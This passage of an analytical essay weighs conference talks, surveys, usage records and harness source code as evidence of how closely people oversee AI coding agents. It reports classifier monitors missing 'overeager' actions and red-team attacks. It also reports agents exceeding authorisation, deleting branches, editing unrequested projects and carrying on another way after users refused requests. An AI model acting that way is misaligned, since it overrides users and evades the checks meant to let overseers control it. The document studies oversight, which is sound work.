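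Several senior executives at Presto had seen the problem. In October 2022 one of them warned colleagues not to quote an "automation rate" to customers, because it implied an absence of supervision "which isn't true". Messages like this are better evidence than a talk because the writers had no outside audience to impress, but researchers can rarely get them. The SEC learned of these through an investigation, and Presto corrected its public statements only after it knew it was being investigated.

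The Presto case is also a reason not to treat all company review of public statements as censorship. According to the SEC, nobody at Presto was formally responsible for ensuring that its filings were accurate, even though false statements to investors can bring legal action. Most conference talks carry less legal risk, so there is little reason to expect them to be more accurate.

### When a company admits a weakness

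Defenders of practitioner sources can reply that self-promotion distorts some statements more than others. People seldom invent facts that harm them, so an admission against the speaker's interest deserves more trust than a boast. A reviewer can apply this rule without access to the system.

A good example is a safeguard in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, the agent originally required the user to approve each command or file change. In "auto mode", a second AI model, acting as a classifier, allows or blocks proposed actions. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, skip this check.

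Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the classifier's error rates on three sets of actions.

| What Anthropic tested | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by its employees' agents | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions |
| Real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | Allowed 17 percent |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7 percent |

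An agent acts overeagerly if, for example, it deletes a project's shared branches after a user asks it to "clean up old branches". Anthropic calls 17 percent "the honest number" and warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems.

The post also discloses that Anthropic let more overeager actions through in return for fewer interruptions, a trade-off that a promotional talk would probably omit. The classifier first applies a fast filter, which alone missed only 6.6 percent of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. A second, slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. Adding it reduced the false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised the misses to 17 percent.

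The 17 percent is still a rough figure because it represents about nine misses out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 percent. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier might do worse on those.

It is also debatable how far the admission went against Anthropic's interest. The post compares auto mode with careful approval, with a sandbox, and with a setting that switches off all permission prompts. Missing 17 percent of dangerous actions looks good beside a setting that stops none of them. Publishing a weakness can also make the rest of a post more believable. The number is most useful for limiting claims about how well the product works. Anthropic is unlikely to have made its own classifier look worse than it was, so a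 reader can be fairly confident that the classifier missed at least about 17 percent of these 52 actions.

The company's later figures served a clearer commercial purpose. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the new default for most subscribers and claimed that business customers who used auto mode completed about 25 percent more code submissions. A research vendor had hired 1,053 testers and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent.

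That difference is large, and the design gives much better evidence than an engineer's impression. But the testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to damage, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose own database was at risk. The comparison is therefore better evidence about auto mode than about people.

Anthropic also reported a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company that designed attacks against the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. These figures include both attacks that Apollo had shown to Anthropic and attacks it had kept secret. Of the secret attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12 percent of the secret attacks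 too, it would now miss about 8 percent, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend much on Anthropic having seen the attacks.

Across these tests, auto mode's miss rate ranges from 5.7 to 17 percent, depending on the set of actions. A speaker could truthfully quote any of these numbers, and a company chooses which safety results to publish. A miss rate quoted in a talk therefore means little unless the speaker describes the test behind it.

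### How much a mention is worth

Reviewers can allow for false and missing mentions if they are willing to estimate how often each occurs. The rates in the following two examples are invented.

Suppose that half of the agents in a set of talks have an approval gate, a step at which the agent must wait for a person. Of the speakers whose agent has a gate, 60 percent mention it. Of those whose agent has none, 20 percent describe one anyway, because they plan to add it, are mistaken or want to impress the audience. In 100 talks, the numbers would be:

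| | Speaker describes a gate | Speaker doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has a gate | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Agent has no gate | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Of the 40 speakers who describe a gate, 30 have one, so a mention raises the probability that an agent has a gate from 50 to 75 percent. Of the 60 who don't, 20 have one, so silence lowers it to 33 percent. A researcher who coded every silent speaker as having no gate would miscode a third of them.

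These estimates depend heavily on the rate of false mentions. If only 5 percent of speakers whose agents had no gate described one, a mention would raise the probability that an agent had a gate to 92 percent. The estimates also depend on how common gates are. If 80 percent of the agents had gates, an agent whose speaker didn't mention one would still have a 67 percent chance of having it.

The second example estimates how many agents in a set have a gate. Talks that describe one come from two groups, speakers who have a gate and mention it, and speakers who have none and describe one anyway. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a screening test misses some sick people and wrongly flags some healthy ones. They correct for it with the Rogan-Gladen formula, which in this case is:

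`true share = (observed share − false-mention rate) / (mention rate − false-mention rate)`

Su and colleagues don't report how many of their 138 talks describe an approval gate. Suppose that 50 did, or 36 percent, and that 60 percent of speakers with a gate mention it, as before. The estimate then depends heavily on the false-mention rate:

| False-mention rate | Estimated share of the 138 agents with a gate |
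|---|---|
| 10 percent | 52 percent |
| 20 percent | 41 percent |
| 30 percent | 21 percent |

If the false-mention rate were 36 percent, the estimate would fall to zero, because false mentions alone could account for all 50 talks. The mention rate matters just as much. With false mentions at 20 percent, the estimate is 27 percent if 80 percent of speakers with a gate mention it, and 81 percent if only 40 percent do.

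Chance adds further uncertainty to the 41 percent estimate. If the 138 talks were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 61 percent. They are not a random sample, and the formula can't correct for agents that nobody gave a talk about, so its result applies only to the agents in the talks.

Reviewers could replace the invented rates with measured ones by choosing 30 of the talks at random and asking each company to demonstrate its approval step or show its configuration. Some companies would refuse, probably including several that had described an approval step they didn't have, so the measured false-mention rate would tend to be too low.

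## Human approval: builders' accounts and usage records

Conference talks alone cannot show how often speakers describe an approval step that doesn't exist. Two other kinds of evidence on human approval are available. Researchers have questioned builders in confidence, and companies that supply the models have examined records of what agents and their users did.

This evidence suggests that most deployed agents have a person nearby, which supports a weak version of the claim that they work under close human supervision. It gives much less support to the stronger version, that a person checks each risky action before the agent takes it. By late 2026, the makers of several coding agents were assigning that check to other models.

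### What builders said in confidence

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the interviewed teams had an agent in production and six had a pilot. The survey included 86 responses about deployed agents. In 68 percent of these systems, the agent runs at most about ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74 percent rely on human evaluation.

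The interviews make the first result plausible. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the order of the agent's steps in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approval requests always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another recommends responses to faults in running systems, and an engineer carries them out. Teams also tended to release agents to their own employees first, much like the staged rollouts that conference speakers describe.

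A limit on steps doesn't require anyone to approve them. Pan and colleagues call the event that ends the count "human intervention" in one place and "user intervention" in another. An agent that runs three searches, answers an employee's question and waits for the next one might therefore count as a three-step agent, even though nobody approved the searches. A single step can also be a payment, so a low count doesn't guarantee that anyone sees a risky action in time to stop it.

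Neither percentage covers all 86 systems, because every survey question was optional. Sixty respondents answered the question about steps, and about 41 gave a number in the lower range. Their share among all 86 would be between 48 percent, if all 26 who skipped the question had longer-running agents, and 78 percent, if none did. Only 31 answered the question about evaluation, so the same calculation gives a range of 27 to 91 percent.

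Later papers omit these details. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on how errors enter long tasks, gives both percentages as findings about 86 systems. It also repeats Pan and colleagues' claim that 74 percent rely "primarily" on human evaluation. The survey let respondents select several methods, and 52 percent selected evaluation by a language model, so the answers show that most of these teams use human evaluation, but not that they rely on it primarily.

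Human evaluation can include work done before launch. The term covers a team whose experts graded test answers for a month and a team whose staff approve every action in production. In two of the interview cases, people check only part of the output. A model scores its confidence in each response, experts receive the low-confidence ones, and the team samples the rest at random. A speaker from either company could truthfully say that humans review the agent's work, even if most responses were sent without anyone reading them.

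### How far confidentiality helps

Pan and colleagues anonymised every team they interviewed, and the interviewers had no affiliation with the teams' organisations. Anonymous engineers gain little from boasting and risk less by admitting a weakness. Some findings are unflattering enough that few companies would choose to announce them at a conference. The interviewed teams put output quality ahead of security, and 15 of the 20 evaluated their agents without a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers.

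Anonymity has less effect on who takes part. The researchers first invited teams at large technology companies in their professional network, and the sample grew from there. Company policy determined who could accept. The researchers distributed the survey through a summit on agents, a meetup, an online course and their own professional networks, so it probably reached few people who were outside that community or had given up on agents.

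They also set out to study teams behind successful systems. That is a sensible way to learn how working agents are designed, but it can't show that human supervision made those agents successful, because abandoned agents may have had just as much supervision.

An anonymous engineer may still want to seem careful to the interviewer, particularly if a mutual contact arranged the interview. Anonymity doesn't correct honest mistakes either, but usage records can expose some of them.

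### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is based on one such set of records. The company drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. A tool call is a request by the model to use a tool, for example to read a file. Anthropic also analysed sessions in its own coding agent, Claude Code, where it could follow a piece of work from start to finish.

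Anthropic's model Claude classified each API call using the instructions and conversation that accompanied it. In 73 percent of the calls, a person appeared to be in the loop in some way. In 80 percent, the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. Only 0.8 percent of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

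Anthropic checked some of the classifications by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For instance, when an agent moderates a customer's message, the conversation contains the customer's words, but the customer isn't directing the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

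These figures are upper bounds only on what was visible to Claude. Suppose an agent drafts a refund and an employee approves it in the company's own payment system. The call would look unsupervised because the approval happens after the draft has left Anthropic's service. Missing such approvals makes the estimate too low, whereas the first error makes it too high. Anthropic can't measure this second error, so the true share could be above or below 73 percent.

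People were involved in 87 percent of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom. Complex tasks leave the agent more to decide, but they aren't necessarily the ones where it can do more damage. Writing a compiler in an isolated folder is complex but fairly harmless, while a single command can delete a customer's account.

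In Claude Code, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

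This is plausible, but users' reasons for interrupting suggest that they were mostly steering the agent. The two most common reasons were to supply technical context or corrections (32 percent) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is explicitly about danger. A user who has switched on automatic approval can prevent a harmful command only by noticing it before it runs, and many commands finish in under a second.

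The two groups may also have differed from the start. The accounts in this comparison opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from their first week, so the data don't show that a typical user becomes twice as permissive with practice.

The study covers one provider, and nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering. Anthropic also has a stake in its recommendation to policymakers. It warned that requiring a person to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and six months later made automated approval the default for most Claude Code subscribers. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis because they don't have the records.

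### Counting systems and counting actions

Anthropic's 73 percent and Pan and colleagues' 74 percent look like independent confirmation of the same fact. They measure different things.

| | Pan and colleagues, steps | Pan and colleagues, evaluation | Anthropic, human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 68 percent | 74 percent | 73 percent |
| Unit | 60 deployed systems | 31 deployed systems | 998,481 tool calls |
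| What the person does | Steps in after at most about ten steps | Judges outputs, before or after launch | Takes part in some way |
| Source of the answer | The builder | The builder | Claude's reading of the context |

The share of agents that need human approval can differ widely from the share of actions that get it, even if every builder surveyed answers correctly. Suppose ten companies have one agent each. Nine of the agents need approval for every action and take 1,000 actions a month each, while the tenth runs unattended and takes 21,000. A survey of the builders would find that 90 percent of the agents need approval, but the logs would show approval for only 9,000 of 30,000 actions, or 30 percent.

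Anthropic acknowledges that its sample gives extra weight to agents that make many calls, such as coding agents that edit files repeatedly. In a review of conference talks, by contrast, each speaker describes one system, so an agent that handles fifty requests a day counts as much as one that handles a million.

Counting systems shows how many companies have adopted approval steps, while counting actions shows how much agents do without a person. Neither count measures safety well, because reading a file gets the same weight as sending money. In Anthropic's sample, about 8,000 calls were irreversible actions. If people had approved all of those calls rather than none, the 73 percent figure would change by less than one point, yet whether they approved them matters more than almost anything else in the data.

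More human review doesn't always mean a more reliable result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. A builder who reported only the share reviewed would make the first system sound safer.

### What "a human reviews it" consists of

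For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025, all of whom used agents at least weekly for professional work. The developers oversaw their agents in four ways.

| Form of oversight | When it happens | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Advance control | Before assigning the task | Wrote standing instructions and listed forbidden actions; some kept the default settings |
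| Joint planning | Before the agent starts work | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces |
| Live monitoring | While the agent works | Very little; a few glanced at logs or the agent's reasoning |
| Later review | After the agent finishes | Compared the changes, ran tests, read some or all of the code |

Most of the effort therefore came before or after the agent acted. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers rarely watched because they had assigned small, quick tasks. This is reasonable for software, where a team can usually discard a bad change before release. It would work poorly for an agent that sends refunds, because a review the next morning can't stop a payment made the night before. When a speaker says that staff review a customer service agent's work, a listener should ask whether the review happens before or after a refund is sent.

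The developers also took shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others accepted passing tests as proof the code was right, even though agents sometimes write the tests too. Many skimmed, and some trusted the agent when the subject was unfamiliar. One developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident if they agreed, but agreement is less reassuring than it seems because models tend to make the same mistakes.

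Two of the interviews show that developers can report reviewing every line of an agent's code whether or not they can judge it well. One developer said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to this developer a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit", but admitted to being no judge of Go. Either could tell an audience that a human reviews all the agent's code.

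Twelve of the 17 were the researchers' colleagues at Microsoft, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The sample is too small and concentrated to show how common each shortcut is, but it is good evidence that the shortcuts exist, because people seldom make up stories about their own carelessness to tell colleagues.

Reviewers may not realise what they have missed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. When a builder reports that reviewers are satisfied with an agent's work, those reviewers may also be confident despite having missed defects.

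### Approval in name and in practice

Surveys from later in 2026 suggest that many people who have an approval step don't use it carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Sixty-three percent said they require approval or warnings before risky actions, but 64 percent said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. At least 27 percent must have said both.

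Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent can also do harm that never appears in the code, such as reading a password file and sending the contents elsewhere. Only 20 percent of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have had trouble discovering such harm afterwards.

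The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven types of action. Wu and colleagues didn't establish why. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't know of one. A gap remained after adjusting for how much they used agents.

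These percentages are rough. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and discarded 380, including duplicates, very fast responses and some from bots. The remaining 203 came from volunteers describing their own habits, and such descriptions can make supervision sound closer than it is. On another question, 57 percent said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, which could be true of someone who glances at the screen every ten minutes.

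A second study found much the same with a different sample. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

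In the same survey, 76.6 percent said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 61.7 percent said they would never give it sensitive data. That should help, provided they recognise the dangerous requests. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

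### What shifted during 2026

Usage records are consistent with the builders' accounts. In August, Anthropic reported that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code. Its earlier post on auto mode had given 93 percent. The difference may reflect a different period or group of users, so it is weak evidence of a trend. A high approval rate also doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless.

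Anthropic's experiment with hired testers is more informative, because every tester faced one plainly dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. An approval step that works in a short demonstration may therefore be much less effective after hours of use.

According to the August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Sixty-two percent of Claude Code's users had either used that setting or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. A speaker who says the product asks before each command would therefore be describing a prompt that a large share of its users have turned off.

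Users took more interest in plans than in individual permission requests, rejecting 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval compared with 3 percent of the requests. This fits with Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier attributed about 70 percent of planning decisions to the user, but only 20 percent of decisions about how to carry out the work. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

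The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied also put much of their effort into joint planning, so people seem to control coding agents mainly by shaping what the agents set out to do. This is real supervision, but it leaves gaps. For example, a user can approve a plan to remove unused files without knowing which files the agent will decide are unused.

Watching agents work has become harder because people run several at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the heaviest 1 percent of daily users among its own staff regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. Someone who spent 12 hours at the screen would have had an average of five agents running at a time. These are unusual users at a company that makes such agents, but no one could follow all of that work as it happened.

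Even people running only a few agents miss moments when an agent needs their attention. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people running parallel coding sessions, participants periodically discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't seen. They most reliably missed requests for clarification and errors, which needed immediate attention. Missing an error is riskier than missing a request for permission, because an agent that carries on after an error may do a lot of harm, while one waiting for permission does none.

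The clearest change is that approval no longer has to come from a person, so "every risky action needs approval" does not imply that a person approves each one. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. The user takes over routine approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar option, in which a separate agent judges requests to act outside the sandbox. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also uses a classifier, but few actions reach it because lists of permitted commands and sandboxing already cover many of them. Product documents describe other approval gates that still require a person.

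It is uncertain whether this makes agents less safe. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own settings, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If auto mode produced more false alarms, its percentage would be lower even if the agents did just as much harm. The experiment with hired testers is better evidence for automation, although it also comes from the company that sells the product.

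All of these later figures concern coding agents, and software is easier to test than most work. Anthropic expects that trust could grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance because of the effort of checking an agent's output. An insurer's staff, for example, may still approve every claim that an agent prepares. The date of a talk about coding agents now matters, because a speaker who said in 2025 that Claude Code asks before running a command described the default correctly, but that default changed for most subscribers in August 2026.

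## Permissions and isolation: builders' accounts and the code

An approval prompt helps only if someone reads it, while a limit in the software itself, such as read-only access or a sandbox, works even when no one is watching. Outsiders usually can't check a builder's account of such limits. Coding agents are the main exception, because many of their makers publish the source code.

Builders find these limits hard to get right. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), builders of software-engineering agents named safety trade-offs as one of six main challenges. They all build or ship the agents they described, and the paper acknowledges that this may encourage "optimistic or idealized accounts". To counter this, the researchers asked for concrete incidents and failures. Reading the code is a stronger check, at least on what a harness can do.

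### Eleven harnesses at fixed versions

Barbaste and colleagues chose eleven harnesses that differ in design, maturity and market position. Four come from companies that also make models: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral's Vibe. The other seven are open-source projects. One of these, OpenClaw, is a personal assistant that works through messaging apps and passes coding tasks to other agents, and the researchers included it for contrast. Because the sample isn't random, their counts can't be used to estimate percentages for coding agents in general, let alone for agents that handle refunds.

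They tied ten of the eleven to an exact version of the public code, such as Codex 0.144.1 from July 2026. Anyone can fetch the same version and repeat the reading, which is rarely possible with a talk. They had also kept the April versions of eight harnesses, so they could compare them with the later ones.

Claude Code is the exception, because Anthropic hadn't published its source and the researchers had to use a snapshot that began circulating in March 2026. The product had changed by July, and they call this part of their analysis "the weakest link on reproducibility". The snapshot also predates the August change to the default, so it is good evidence of how Anthropic had built the permission system by March, but not of what a new user gets today.

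People who read source code make mistakes too. In their April edition, Barbaste and colleagues named the wrong language for Codex's policy rules. They also attributed to size the fact that only the two largest harnesses had their own sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows. They then added Hermes, with about 642,000 lines of code, and OpenCode, with about 578,000, neither of which has any operating-system isolation. Eight systems were too few to support the pattern. A review of a few dozen talks could easily produce a similar one, though with source code anyone can open the files and find the error.

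### From a spending cap to a sandbox

The harnesses differ more in their safety controls than in almost anything else the researchers compared.

| Harness | What decides whether an action runs | Isolation the harness offers |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Limits on cost, steps and time; optional confirmation | Containers or similar, if the user chooses them |
| Aider | Confirmation by the user | None |
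| Pi | Nothing by default; extensions can add a check | None built in |
| OpenClaw | Access rights for each connection; approval for some actions | None |
| OpenCode | Rules that allow most actions inside the project by default | None |
| Mistral Vibe | "Always", "ask" or "never" for each tool, with finer rules for files and commands | None |
| Hermes | Lists of forbidden and dangerous commands; optional review by a model | Depends on where the user runs it; none when it runs directly on the user's machine |
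| OpenHands | Risk ratings from a model and from fixed rules | Containers or remote machines |
| Claude Code (March snapshot) | Rules and hooks, then a classifier, then the user | Operating-system sandbox, if the user turns it on |
| Gemini CLI | Four approval modes, each with its own policy | Operating-system sandbox on three platforms |
| Codex | Policy rules, hooks and a reviewing model | Operating-system sandbox on three platforms |

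The limits in mini-SWE-agent stop an agent that runs for too long or costs too much, but they don't block a harmful first command. Barbaste and colleagues consider them sufficient for running benchmarks but inadequate for production, which seems right.

Pi's developers are unusually frank about having left safety controls out on purpose, and the code matches their account. Pi's tools run with all the rights of the person who started it, and the developers argue in the documentation that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The only built-in check is whether the user trusts a project enough to load its settings and extensions. Users can add an approval step, and the example that comes with Pi is about 80 lines long.

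An accurate description of OpenCode's permissions could still mislead an audience. The program analyses the structure of each command, so if a user clicks "always allow" for saving a change with the version-control tool Git, the permission covers only that kind of command. A speaker could truthfully call this fine-grained control, but by default OpenCode allows nearly everything inside the project folder. It asks for approval when the agent tries to reach outside the folder, tries to read a file of the kind that often holds passwords, or keeps repeating itself. The code also contains a second permission system that denies by default, so a reader has to find out which one applies.

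Hermes blocks twelve patterns of destructive command even in its most permissive setting, when users have switched off approvals. It also scans the text that reaches the agent, such as instruction files and tool descriptions, for hidden instructions. A talk that mentioned only the lack of a sandbox would make Hermes sound less protected than it is.

In OpenHands, the agent rates the risk of each of its own actions, and separate checks with fixed rules rate it too. The harness uses the highest risk rating, and if a check breaks, it treats the action as high risk. Whoever sets up OpenHands decides whether a person must confirm every action, only the risky ones, or none. Two installations running the same code can therefore differ in whether they ask before risky actions.

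Codex has the most layers of safeguards. A user or company writes rules that allow a command, forbid it or require approval. Each rule can include examples of commands it should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests the rule against them when it loads the file, so a badly written rule fails before an agent relies on it. Hooks, small programs the user supplies, can also block an action. If a command would need the user's approval, a second model called Guardian can examine it first. Guardian receives a short version of the session, the exact action and a written policy, and must return a verdict in a fixed format. If it takes too long or returns something unreadable, Codex treats that as a refusal.

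In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. Certain folders stay read-only even inside an area where the agent may write. Guardian can misjudge a command because it is a model, whereas the operating system applies the same limits however persuasive the agent's text is. Barbaste and colleagues count sandboxes among the safety features that take the most work to build in the harnesses that have them.

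### What a speaker may mean by "sandbox"

Suppose a speaker says, "Our coding agent runs in a sandbox." In Codex, that would mean isolation by the operating system. In OpenHands, it could mean a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files. In OpenCode's code, "sandbox" refers to a worktree, a second working copy of the project's files. A worktree keeps the agent's edits apart from the user's, but it doesn't confine the agent. A listener should ask which part of the computer enforces the limit and what the agent can still reach.

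The claim that an agent "asks first" is just as imprecise. Gemini CLI has a mode that only lets the agent read and plan, a default mode that asks about each tool call, a mode that approves file edits automatically, and a mode meant for automated runs that approves everything. In the Claude Code snapshot, an agent working in the background can't show the user a prompt, so the harness refuses any action that would need one. A speaker who demonstrates the default mode shows only one of several ways the same program can behave.

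Source code shows which modes exist and which one is the default, but not which mode people use. Usage records such as Anthropic's can show that. Employers may also limit the choice. Codex lets a company's administrators set restrictions that users can't override, so agents running the same version at two companies could have very different freedom. Barbaste and colleagues read the programs without running them, so they can describe a safeguard's design but not how often it works.

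The details change quickly. Of the eight harnesses in both editions, one had a reviewing model in April and two had one in July. Mistral also deleted a "Never Commit" rule from Vibe's instructions to the model. The researchers now separate inventory claims, such as lists of features, from structural claims about how the parts fit together. They found that inventory claims go out of date within weeks, while structural claims have held up so far. Reviewers of talks could make the same distinction and date every safeguard they list.

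### Thirty-one declarations in ten thousand repositories

Harness code contains the controls that developers offer. Some of the choices users make are also public, because software projects often store agent instructions and settings alongside their code. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, scanned 10,008 public repositories, or project folders, on the code-hosting site GitHub and found 6,145 agent configuration files in 846 of them. A program searched these files for explicit permission declarations, such as a list of tools the agent may use. After manual removal of false matches, 31 files (0.5 percent) had one. By comparison, 33 percent of the files that control GitHub Actions, a service for automating tests and releases, declared permissions.

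The data can't show that almost nobody limits what coding agents can do, mainly because the percentage counts files. The 846 repositories had about seven agent files each, and most projects probably don't need to declare permissions in every one. If each repository had declared them in exactly one file, the result would still have been only 14 percent. The 31 files could represent at most 3.7 percent of the repositories, which is still low but seven times the percentage for files.

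The comparison with GitHub Actions is also uneven. Actions files have a standard way to declare permissions and agent files don't, so declarations were much harder for the program to detect in agent files. Madatha calls the program fragile and the result only indicative. The paper gives the number of false matches once as 6 of 19 and once as 6 of 37, and only the second is consistent with 31 confirmed matches. The manual check removed false matches but didn't cover declarations the program had missed. The program would have had to miss about 2,000 to bring agent files level with Actions files, which seems unlikely. Declarations in agent files are therefore probably uncommon.

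The repositories also don't seem to match the selection rule, which required each to contain at least one file of the types in the scan. Agent files appeared in 8 percent and Actions files in 49 percent, so at least 42 percent had neither. The scan ignored very short files, which may explain some of this, but probably not all. Madatha also has an interest in the result, since the paper proposes the author's own system, Rel(AI)Build, for managing agent permissions.

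Many limits are set in places the scan didn't cover. A user's personal settings normally stay on the user's own computer, and a company's restrictions may come from its central device management. Codex can load its policy rules from a folder outside the project. Madatha lists Codex as having no enforcement in its project configuration, while Barbaste and colleagues found four layers of protection in the harness. Both can be right, because the project configuration and the harness are separate. A project with no permission declaration may therefore run its agents in a strict sandbox or with no limits at all.

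Many projects do write limits in ordinary language. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories in October for two common instruction files, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. About 26 percent had at least one. In a sample that a model coded, 78 percent of the projects with such instructions prohibited something. Some prohibitions are unrelated to safety, such as those about trivial tests or crediting AI in a commit message. All the prohibitions are only requests to the model, which de Macedo ranks as the weakest kind of control.

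These two studies used different samples, so their percentages can't be combined. But they suggest how a speaker could sincerely say "We don't allow our agents to touch the production database" when the only limit is a sentence in a text file. An examiner would ask what happens if an agent tries to access the database anyway.

### The limits people say they set

Salerno and colleagues asked people who use coding agents what they would let the agents do. Of the 107 respondents to these questions, 98 percent were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. About 82 percent were more willing to grant requests in an isolated environment, and 81 percent were more willing when the request had clear bounds. However, 69 percent were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 56 percent said they would never give it administrator rights.

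These preferences are sensible and match the controls that many harness developers provide, but users can refuse an action only if the harness prompts them for approval. Pi doesn't do this by default, and OpenCode does it for only a few kinds of action inside a project. Someone who would "never" allow an action may therefore be using an agent that can already take it. Setting limits in advance is more reliable, and about half of the respondents (50.5 percent) said they do this. One interviewee described directories and commands that are off-limits to the agent from the start. Forty percent said they let agents run with little active monitoring, which could be reasonable or reckless depending on what limits are in place.

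Three of the 18 interviewees also said they pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment. This may be a good use of their time if the environment is an operating-system sandbox, but a worktree that someone calls a sandbox provides much less protection. Calling a worktree a sandbox in a talk could therefore do real harm if another team copies the design.

A limit can also work as intended and still fail to keep an agent on its task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too without exceeding its permissions. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users need separate ways to reject one action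 and to rule out an entire approach. A speaker's claim that an agent "can only touch the workspace" may be true even if the agent does things there that nobody asked for.

The study relies on what people said, not on their settings or logs, and its results give some reason to be cautious about these self-reports. Seventy-three percent of the 115 survey respondents thought they fully understood their agent's behaviour, while almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves, described partial understanding or none. The respondents' wishes may be better evidence than their confidence. Fifty-six percent wanted finer control over permissions, and 58 percent wanted lasting records of what the agent had done.

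### Do builders use agent frameworks?

Talks, interviews and source code seem to contradict each other about frameworks, the libraries that supply ready-made parts of an agent. Frameworks matter for safeguards because they may also supply the approval step.

| Source | Who or what it covers | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
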